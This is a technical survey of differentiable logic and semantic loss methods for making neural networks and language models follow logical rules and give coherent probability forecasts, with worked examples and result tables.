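The consistency losses used three collections of unlabelled inputs:

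- The labelled pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped, and no label for the swapped pair.
- 100,000 pairs of image captions, in both orders, for the symmetry loss.
- 100,000 triples of captions, for the transitivity loss.

The researchers measured violations on a separate set of 100,000 caption triples. They repeated the experiment with between 1% and 100% of the labelled data and averaged three runs for each amount. In the table, ρ is the global violation rate and τ is the conditional violation rate.

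| Labels | Second round of training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry ρ | Symmetry τ | Transitivity ρ | Transitivity τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Labels only | 80.3% | 71.0% | 32.4% | 75.0% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| 1% | Labels and rules | 80.6% | 71.1% | 7.8% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 100% | Labels only | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 100% | Labels and rules | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

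The BERT model trained on the rules with 1% of the labels was more consistent on all four measures than the ordinary model trained on every label. Most of the improvement in symmetry came from the swapped training pairs, which alone cut the global rate of symmetry violations from 19.3% to 6.2% with all the labels. They also cut transitivity violations from 4.5% to 3.0%, even though training did not yet include a transitivity loss.

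Li and colleagues write that their losses can "almost annihilate" the inconsistencies. This describes the global rates better than the conditional ones. After training with all the labels, the model still broke the symmetry rule in a quarter of the cases where the rule applied. The results for the individual transitivity rules come from a single run, in which the conditional rate for the Berlin rule fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%, while its global rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%. The model had mostly stopped making the predictions that trigger the rule, as part of a general shift towards "neutral". Conditional rates fell more for the two rules that begin with a neutral label, from 9.0% to 1.8% and from 9.3% to 4.8%.

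Accuracy on the standard tests hardly changed, so training for consistency did no real harm there but didn't correct many wrong answers either. Accuracy held up partly because the researchers chose the weights λ that gave the best accuracy on held-out labelled data. Larger values made that accuracy significantly worse. The chosen weights for the caption triples were tiny, from 0.001 with all the labels down to 0.000001 with 1% of them.

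Negation tests by Richardson and colleagues showed in 2026 that models newer and larger than BERT still have this problem.

### Searching for sentences that break the rules

The transitivity loss was positive on only 6.8% of the triples in the first pass over the data with all the labels, because randomly drawn captions seldom trigger the transitivity rules. Minervini and Riedel had already tried a more targeted method in 2018, searching for sentences on which the current model badly breaks a rule.

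They used five rules: symmetry, one transitivity rule, the weaker neutrality rule, a rule that every sentence entails itself, and a rule that if P entails H, H must not contradict P. Their loss is the amount by which the antecedent's probability exceeds the consequent's, or zero if it doesn't, with "and" computed as Gödel's minimum. For the Berlin numbers, the loss would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its gradient raises c(P,Z) and lowers c(H,Z), the smaller of the two antecedent probabilities, but is zero with respect to e(P,H).

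The search starts with sentences from the training set or a language model and makes small edits, such as changing a word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence. It keeps edits that increase the loss, provided that a language model still rates the sentences as plausible English. Otherwise, the search could break the rules with gibberish. In one case, editing a pair of sentences about a swimming dog raised the loss from 0.00 to 0.99, almost the maximum. Training alternates between finding high-loss sentences and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on them, along with the ordinary loss on labelled pairs.

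Minervini and Riedel applied this to three networks that predate BERT. Before adversarial training, the weakest broke the symmetry rule in 46.2% of the cases where it applied and failed to predict that a sentence entails itself 23.8% of the time. For the strongest, the figures were 9.8% and 1.0%. The training reduced the violations sharply, but no network's accuracy on the SNLI test set rose by more than 0.3 points.

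The gains were much larger on difficult pairs. The researchers built test sets from the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a network was most inconsistent, plus swapped versions that they labelled by hand. One network's accuracy on its own set rose from 47.4% to 83.3%, and another's from 51.5% to 92.5%. Because each set favours pairs that the original network got wrong, these gains are weak evidence of improvement on ordinary inputs. But the trained networks also did better on sets built from each other's failures, so they had learned more than how to handle their own worst cases. The researchers used the same rules to train the networks and to select the test pairs, so these results don't show whether the networks would also follow other rules better.

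### DL2: a loss that measures distance from the rule

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate logic without a t-norm. Their system assigns 0 to a rule that holds and a positive number, with no upper limit, to one that fails. Its basic statements are comparisons between numbers, and the main translations are:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a is too large.
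- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either is zero.

DL2 has no separate translation for "not", so it rewrites the negation of a ≤ b, for example, as b < a. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that DL2 has no separate translation for implication either, so "A implies B" becomes "not A, or B".

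DL2 can express the Berlin rule as "e(P,H) ≤ 0.5, or c(H,Z) ≤ 0.5, or c(P,Z) ≥ 0.5". For the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the three comparisons have losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to give a total loss of 0.024. DL2 can also express the rule as the single comparison e(P,H) × c(H,Z) ≤ c(P,Z), which gives a loss of 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. The second version is stricter, since it can fail even when the predicted labels obey the rule. DL2 is more flexible than a t-norm because it allows any comparison, but the user has to decide exactly what the rule should require of the numbers. T-norm logics have a longer history of theoretical study. According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), they are the only translations of this kind that come with a theory of formal proofs.

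Fischer and colleagues designed DL2's sum to avoid the vanishing gradients of the Łukasiewicz "and". Suppose that two outputs should both equal 1 but currently equal 0.2. The Łukasiewicz "and" is zero and stays zero under small changes to the outputs, so its gradient is zero. The DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent on it raises both outputs.

Like Minervini and Riedel, Fischer and colleagues search for inputs that violate a rule. Their inputs are images, whose pixels vary almost continuously, so the search can follow a gradient. One rule required every image within a small distance of a training image to get a high probability for that training image's label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the share of test cases for which the search found no violation rose from 0% to 99.95%, with accuracy unchanged at 92.18%. Other rules lowered accuracy. For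 example, limiting how fast the outputs may change as the input changes cut accuracy on a set of clothing images from 92.8% to 81.1%. Searching also made each pass over the data about ten times slower.

In one experiment with unlabelled data, a network sorted photographs into 100 classes, which belong to 20 groups such as people and trees. The rule required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1, so the network could split its probability between "boy" and "man" but not between "boy" and "bicycle". Applying this rule to unlabelled photographs raised the share of cases that satisfied it from 74.8% to 90.9%, and accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%.

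The second experiment used no labels. A network learned to predict the length of the shortest path from a starting point to every other point in a graph, a set of points joined by links. The rules required the starting point to be at distance 0, no distance to be negative, the distances of two linked points to differ by at most one step, and every other point to be exactly one step farther away than one of its neighbours. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct distances and far below the 0.668 of always guessing 1. Rules could replace labels here because only the true distances satisfy all of them. BERT still needed annotated pairs because many wrong sets of labels satisfy the NLI rules.

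## How can a loss measure the exact meaning of a rule?

The way a rule is written can decide whether a t-norm loss teaches a network anything. Suppose a network must choose exactly one of three classes, A, B and C. One way to write this rule lists the allowed cases: A alone, or B alone, or C alone. Another requires at least one class and forbids each pair: A or B or C, not both A and B, not both A and C, not both B and C. The two versions mean the same thing. If a network gives the classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their truth values are:

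| Logic | List of allowed cases | At least one, and no pair |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2 | 1 |

The Łukasiewicz loss is 1.61 for the first version and zero for the second, so training on the second would change nothing. The second version's loss is zero whenever the three probabilities add up to one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, had this problem when they tried the second version on images of handwritten digits. Its truth value stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not produce a useful signal. The two versions have the same Gödel value, 0.6, but it would not change if B had a probability of 0.4 and C had zero.

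### Adding up the outputs that obey the rule

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed as a replacement, starts from a question about chance. Imagine each yes-or-no output of the network as a biased coin that lands on "yes" with the probability the network gives it. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that, after one toss of every coin, the results obey the rule:

L(α, p) = −log Σ_{y ⊨ α} ( Π_{i: yᵢ = 1} pᵢ × Π_{i: yᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ) )

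Here α is the rule, pᵢ is the probability of output i, and y is one complete assignment of yes (1) or no (0) to the outputs. The sum runs over every assignment that satisfies α. For "exactly one of three", there are three such assignments:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only A | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 |
| Only B | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 |
| Only C | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028 |
| Total | 0.514 |

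The loss is −ln 0.514, or about 0.67. The remaining probability, 0.486, belongs to results with no class or more than one. Since the sum depends only on which assignments obey the rule, every equivalent way of writing the rule gives the same loss.

Only one assignment breaks the Berlin rule, so with the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the total probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496 and the loss is 0.70. For a simple implication between two different statements, the total probability equals the product t-norm's value for "not A, or B". They differ on "A implies A", where the t-norm's value can be below 1. The total probability is always 1 because each assignment makes A either true or false, and the rule holds in both cases.

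Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant multiple, that meets a list of requirements. Among them are:

- A stricter rule never has a lower loss.
- A rule that always holds has a loss of zero.
- A rule that fixes a single output gives the same loss as a label, which is cross-entropy.
- The losses of two rules about separate outputs add up.
- If two rules can't both hold, the probabilities that correspond to their losses add up to the probability for "one or the other".

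The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because its last two requirements nearly force the loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability, computed as if the network's outputs were independent. Someone who rejects that independence assumption has no reason to accept the list of requirements.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

An ordinary classifier's predictions always satisfy the exactly-one rule, but the rule can still teach it something, since semantic loss falls to zero only when the classifier is certain:

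| Probabilities of A, B and C | Semantic loss |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.81 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the probability of A is strictly between 0 and 1, A's coin can land either way, and at least one of those two results breaks the rule however the other coins land. Any uncertain output therefore leaves some probability on a violation.

If the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and the other two classes 0.3 and 0.1, a training step raises A's probability and lowers the other two. On an unlabelled picture, the loss therefore favours whichever class the network already considers most likely. The loss contains no information about which class is right, so the network needs labelled examples to make its first guesses reasonably good.

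The unlabelled pictures help because examples of one class tend to lie close together. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line separating two groups of points. When only a few points have labels, many lines separate them correctly, including some that cut through a dense cluster of unlabelled points. The classifier is uncertain about points near its dividing line, so reducing its uncertainty about the unlabelled points moves the line into the empty space between the clusters.

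Some rules don't force a choice in this way. If B is certainly true, "A implies B" has a loss of zero even when the network is completely uncertain about A. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second term that penalizes uncertainty only among outputs that obey the rule, because penalizing all uncertainty could make the network confident in a forbidden output.

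### Results on images, routes and rankings

In 2018, Xu and colleagues hid most of the labels in three image datasets and trained a network on the remaining labels with the exactly-one loss added. The table compares the network's test accuracy with the accuracies of the same network trained only on the labelled images and of ladder networks, a more elaborate method that was then among the best.

| Images | Labels | Labels only | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
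|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Clothing | 1,000 | 80.9% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

Semantic loss improves accuracy a lot when labels are scarce, but most of its gain on digits can be achieved without logic. With 100 labels, a plain penalty on uncertainty, which uses no rule, reached 96.3%. Self-training, which turns the network's confident predictions into pseudo-labels, reached 72.6%, less than training on the labels alone. With every label available, semantic loss made almost no difference, because the network already satisfied the rule on nearly all its training images. The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that another method had already beaten it by 5 points.

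A logical loss can also cover rules that a plain penalty on uncertainty can't express. Xu and colleagues tested two such rules with all the labels present. The first required a connected route, in a task where a network had to mark the shortest route between two points on a four-by-four grid with a third of its links removed. The second required a valid ranking, in a task where a network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four others.

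| Task | Training | Single outputs correct | Whole answer valid | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Labels only | 85.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Route | With semantic loss | 83.1% | 69.9% | 28.5% |
| Ranking | Labels only | 75.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Ranking | With semantic loss | 72.4% | 55.3% | 13.6% |

A network can get most single outputs right and still almost never produce a valid route. Semantic loss slightly lowered accuracy on single outputs but greatly increased the share of valid routes. It helped the network produce valid routes more than it helped it find the correct ones, so the share of valid routes that were also correct fell from about 80% to about 41%.

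### The cost of the sum

The sum has three terms for "exactly one of three", but n outputs have 2ⁿ possible assignments. The grid's 24 links can be marked in almost 17 million ways. Computer scientists call this calculation weighted model counting, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies the rule. In general, it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

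Many rules have a structure that allows a shortcut. "Exactly one of A, B and C" splits into two cases that can't both occur: A holds and neither B nor C does, or A fails and exactly one of B and C holds. For the same probabilities:

- Neither B nor C: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Exactly one of B and C: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34
- Total: 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.514

Each added class requires only a few more operations in this scheme, whereas the number of operations needed to write out every case grows with the square of the number of classes.

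Knowledge compilation generalizes this calculation. A program converts the rule into a circuit of AND and OR gates, then replaces each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition. The result is exact if the circuit meets two conditions. The inputs of each AND gate must depend on separate outputs of the network, so that their probabilities multiply. At most one input of each OR gate can be true at a time, so that adding their probabilities counts nothing twice. The product t-norm gave 0.46 and 0.56 instead of 0.514 because it treats the parts of the formula as independent even where they share outputs.

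One pass up the circuit gives the loss and one pass down gives the gradient, each in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Compilation happens once, before training. The underlying difficulty remains because in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the rule, as Ahmed and colleagues note. Compilation works in practice when the rule contains many repeated sub-problems, as rules about rankings and routes do.

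### When the outputs are not independent

Tossing one coin per output treats the outputs as independent for a given input. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and nothing in it favours one over the other. The right answer is "exactly one of the two, with equal chances", which two independent coins can't represent. If each has a probability of one half, they select both animals a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. The rule that exactly one animal is present therefore holds with a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The network can reduce the loss only by favouring one animal without evidence. Van Krieken and colleagues criticized the independence assumption in 2024 for pushing networks towards such overconfidence.

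The same pressure made the unlabelled images useful. It helps when each input has one right answer that the network can learn to find, but it does harm when the input itself leaves the answer uncertain.

A network can avoid the assumption by producing its outputs one at a time, each depending on the ones before, as language models do with tokens. But the sum then becomes much harder to compute. Even finding the probability that the third token is "dog" requires summing over every possible pair of first and second tokens, which is 2.5 billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000. Each later position multiplies that number by 50,000, and a rule may concern all the tokens at once.

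Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, replace the exact sum with an estimate around a text that the model has actually produced:

1. The model writes a sample text.
2. At each position, the method tries every alternative token, leaves the rest of the text as it is, and has the model compute the probability of each altered text.
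3. Rescaling these numbers gives the probability of each token at that position, given all the others.
4. The method treats the resulting probabilities as independent and passes them through the rule's circuit.

Suppose a model answers two questions in turn, whether a picture shows a cat and whether it shows an animal, under the rule that a cat is an animal. It gives yes–yes a probability of 0.6, yes–no 0.2, no–yes 0.1 and no–no 0.1. The rule excludes only yes–no, so the true probability that it holds is 0.8. The estimate from the sample yes–yes uses the probability of "cat" given "animal", which is 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and the probability of "not an animal" given "cat", which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them gives an estimated 0.21 chance of a violation, so the estimated probability that the rule holds is 0.79. The other samples give worse estimates, and the average over all four, weighted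 by their probabilities, is 0.76.

The paper compares networks with independent outputs to networks that generate answers step by step. The two tasks were completing sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells and finding a route with the lowest total weight across a map from the computer game Warcraft II.

| Network | Sudoku solved | Cheapest route found | Valid route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 16.8% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
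| Independent outputs, semantic loss | 22.1% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Step by step | 22.4% | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Step by step, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2% | 66.0% | 79.0% |

Generating the answer step by step helped at least as much as adding a rule to independent outputs, although the networks also differed in other ways. Adding the rule to step-by-step generation improved the score for complete answers by about another 4 to 6 points.

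A third experiment used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a rule that forbade a list of slurs and swear words. The model continued almost 100,000 prompts 25 times each, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. For the original model, 34.1% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Training the model on its own non-toxic text lowered this to 14.1%. Adding the rule lowered it to 9.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly better than it did after training on non-toxic text alone.

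Part of this effect goes beyond avoiding the listed words. Blocking those words left the rate at 27.9% in the original model and 10.7% in the model trained on non-toxic text, both higher than in the model trained with the rule.

### Training a language model on facts and rules

Semantic loss can be computed exactly if the model is asked about each statement separately. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) asked a model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?" and used the probability of each "yes" as the probability that the statement is true. For the rule that flowers are mortal, the loss is then −log(1 − a(1 − b)), where a is the probability that a daffodil is a flower and b is the probability that it is mortal.

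The model could satisfy this rule by treating "a daffodil is a flower" as false. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known fact to the constraint, which becomes "flower implies mortal, and a daffodil is a flower". This holds only if a daffodil is both a flower and mortal, so the loss becomes −log a − log b, where a and b are the probabilities the model gives to those two statements. This is the ordinary loss for two labelled facts, though an annotator supplied only the fact that a daffodil is a flower, and its mortality follows from the rule.

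The model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering network with 770 million parameters. The training data had 2,224 rules and 1,072 true or false statements about seven subjects. The test used 12,636 statements about 85 other subjects. In the table, F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is one minus the conditional violation rate.

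| Training | Facts used | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with external solver | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Facts only | Antecedents | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Facts and rules | Antecedents | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Facts only | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Facts and rules | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Facts only | 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Facts and rules | 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
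| Facts only | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Facts and rules | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ConCoRD uses an external solver and leaves the model unchanged. A second model checks the first model's answers for contradictions, and the solver then picks the set of answers that fits together best. Training on facts and rules did better than ConCoRD and adds no computation when the model answers questions. However, that training included facts and rules from the test's own domain, which the model used with ConCoRD had not been trained on.

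The score of 0.03 for ordinary training is also a weak baseline. About 90% of the facts were false, so the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything, and it never saw the statements that the rules would have let it deduce. The comparisons with 5% to 75% of the facts are fairer. The rules clearly helped at 5%, but from 10% upwards ordinary training had a slightly higher F1. Rules can make up for missing facts, but they add little once the model has seen the facts themselves. The experiment also covers only one small model and one collection of facts.

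### Making violations impossible

Semantic loss is a penalty, so a trained network can still break the rule. A hard constraint layer removes that possibility. It sits at the end of the network, gives every forbidden assignment a probability of zero and rescales the rest. In a semantic probabilistic layer, a design from 2022, the final probability of an assignment y is

p(y) = q(y) c(y) / Z

where q(y) is the probability from the network, c(y) is zero if y breaks the rule, and Z is the total that makes the results add up to one. In the simplest case, c(y) is 1 for every allowed assignment. The probabilities 0.378, 0.108 and 0.028 then become 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05 after division by 0.514. This divisor is the same sum as in semantic loss, which equals −log Z.

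This kind of layer also handles the blurred photograph. The coins for cat and dog give "only cat" and "only dog" a probability of one quarter each. Rescaling raises each to one half, so the network can give both answers equal probability without breaking the rule.

The guarantee requires running the circuit for every prediction, not just during training. The layer also learns from labels, whereas semantic loss can use unlabeled inputs. If the rule is wrong, a hard layer makes some correct answers impossible, while a penalty only makes them less likely.

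### Rules written by language models

Writing a rule as a formula usually takes an expert. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models could do it from a plain-English description. On 18 tasks, including sudoku, sushi rankings and road scenes, it compared the outputs each generated formula allows with those an expert's formula allows.

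Three models of different sizes wrote rules for training. From detailed descriptions, they produced 41 usable rules out of 54, and 37 of these matched the expert's rule exactly. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable rule for every task. The other two, Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3-8B, failed on six and seven tasks respectively, partly because some rules contradicted themselves or left out variables.

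As a semantic loss, the rules mostly made outputs more consistent without making them more accurate. For sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 6% to at least 95% with the generated rules, while F1 rose from 0.16 to between 0.22 and 0.26. Sudoku had the largest gain in F1:

| Rule used in training | F1 | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 11% |
| Expert's | 0.85 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b's | 0.85 | 26% |
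| Qwen3-8B's | 0.89 | 42% |

All three rules allow exactly the same grids, so the gain comes from having the rule, whoever wrote it. The gain is also uncertain, because the F1 of the network without a rule varied by about 0.10 between training runs. In every case, more than half of the grids were still invalid.

Rules that were too strict did the most harm. For the kand-logic-2 task, Qwen3-8B wrote a rule that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs and so ruled out most of the correct answers in the training data. Used as a penalty, the rule lowered the share of valid outputs from 66% to 42% and F1 by 0.05. In a hard layer, F1 was 0.11 lower than with the expert's rule. Rules that were too loose did much less damage in a hard layer. One set of generated rules for CIFAR-10 allowed about 19 times too many outputs but lowered F1 by only 0.06 to 0.07, probably because the network learned from the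 labels to avoid the extra ones.

The quality of the description mattered as much as the choice of model. With less detailed descriptions, only about half of the usable rules matched the expert's, and F1 in a hard layer averaged 0.12 to 0.15 below the result with the expert's rules. With detailed descriptions, the average gap was less than 0.03.

Rules with the right meaning did not always give good results. For sudoku, all three models wrote correct rules from the short description, but F1 in a hard layer was 0.23 to 0.49 lower than with the expert's equivalent rule. Bortolotti and colleagues report this exception without explaining it. This may be because the layer's adjustable values belong to the compiled circuit, and equivalent formulas can compile into circuits of different shapes. The shape may therefore affect how a hard layer trains, although it doesn't change the value of semantic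 loss.

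## How can probability estimates be trained to agree with one another?

A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3 and a dry day 0.7 is being consistent, yet semantic loss would push these probabilities towards 0 and 1. Training forecasts to agree requires a measure of inconsistency that is zero whenever the probabilities are consistent with one another, however uncertain the forecasts are.

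### Dutch books and arbitrage profit

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a stated probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of p should be willing to buy or sell, for p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that guarantees one side a profit. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 and no rain 0.6, a bettor can sell it half a ticket on each for a total of 0.55. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the bettor pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.05.

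De Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. Probabilities with this property are called coherent.

To find the best Dutch book, a program first lists the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for sales. The arbitrage profit is

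ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner minimum is the bettor's gain in the worst outcome, and the maximum is that gain under the best bets. Without the limit on the total number of tickets, the bettor could multiply any guaranteed gain indefinitely. The whole problem is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently.

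The formula uses only the stated probabilities and M, which follows from the definitions of the events. A program can therefore test a forecast for 2036 today, before the outcome is known.

The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest x for which the stated probabilities can be made coherent by moving each one by at most x. In the rain example, lowering both probabilities by 0.05 gives 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1.

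Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns:

| Event | Stated probability | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a ticket |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a ticket |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a ticket |

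The first two ranges together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy tickets on the two narrow ranges for 0.2611 and sell one on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the winning ticket pays what the bettor owes on the wide one, and if it lands outside both, nobody owes anything. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three coherent.

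### How incoherent are language models' forecasts?

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models for 100 stock-days, each a pairing of one stock with one date in late 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The next return could fall in one of four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

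The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 across the 15 models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

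The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), even though the coherence test uses no outcomes. But more capable models may be better at both tasks, and some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would improve both scores. The relation also depends on which rules the test covers. On questions drawn from news articles, Paleka and colleagues found that arbitrage violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.71 for a rule about conditional probability but at −0.36 for the negation rule. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

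Further tests used only GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. In one, the prompt included one of seven irrelevant notes from the user. Most of the notes, including a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Coherence fell most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or offered a guess of 70% while admitting it was uninformed. Irrelevant details could raise the arbitrage profit tenfold.

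Little of the incoherence comes from random variation between answers. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only a little. But asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the arbitrage profit almost to the level of rounding error. Making answers agree is therefore harder when the model gives them separately than when it sees the related questions together.

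### Correcting forecasts at answer time

One way to make forecasts agree is to leave the model unchanged and correct its answers with a separate program. Paleka and colleagues' program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates questions related to the user's, gets the model's forecast for each, and calculates the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit the original forecasts. It then returns the corrected probability for the user's question. If the model forecasts 0.7 and 0.4 for two wordings of the same question, the corrected probability is 0.555.

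Their measure of arbitrage profit assumes a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, so its values can't be compared with those of Andrews and Sarkar. It gives about 0.01 for the probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 in the rain example, where the linear program gives 0.05. It also penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. If an event has probability 0.89 and its negation 0.01, their sum differs from 1 by 0.1, as in the rain example, but the measure gives about 0.06.

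The correction doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a model gives three successive rewordings of a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. When a user asks the first, the program reconciles it with the second and returns about 0.55, but when a user asks the second, the program reconciles it with the third and returns about 0.65. Repeating the correction brings such answers closer together, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. Using all ten of the researchers' rules takes 49 calls for one question, and four rounds would take almost 6 million, or roughly $2,500 with GPT-4o-mini.

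Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few rules. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles. The "both events" column refers to the limits on the probability that two events both happen.

| Rule used, after four rounds | Negation checks failed | Paraphrase checks failed | "Both events" checks failed | Average violation, ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
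| No correction | 43% | 27% | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Average over Q and not Q | 53% | 18% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation greatly reduced negation failures but more than tripled failures on the "both events" rule and worsened the Brier score. Correcting for the last rule, under which the probability of P must equal its average over the cases where Q does and doesn't happen, gave the best results overall. Even so, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on rules that the correction didn't use.

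Projecting a set of forecasts onto the nearest coherent probabilities never worsens its Brier score. The forecasts form a point in a space with one coordinate per event. Each possible outcome is also a point, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points. Projection moves an incoherent point closer to every coherent point, including the outcome that occurs. In the rain example, projection changes 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if it rains and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. Predd and colleagues published this result in 2009, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends it to projections that enforce only some of the rules. The guarantee doesn't extend to training, because a training step changes weights that affect many answers at once. Such a step can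 reduce the violation by moving the forecasts towards any coherent point, such as 0.5 for everything or certainty in the wrong answer.

The guarantee also applies only to the set as a whole, so individual forecasts can get worse. If it rains, the projection will have made the forecast for rain worse by lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45, but it will have improved the forecast for no rain by slightly more. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the user's question, so the improvement can be in answers that it discards. This may partly explain why its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

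### From measurement to penalty

Training could instead change the model so that its separate answers agree without extra questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes adding the arbitrage profit from the linear program to the training loss. De Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so if the arbitrage profit is zero, no other test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. Satisfying a list of separate rules, such as the ten Paleka and colleagues used, does not guarantee this. The profit also changes continuously with the stated probabilities, so training can reduce it gradually.

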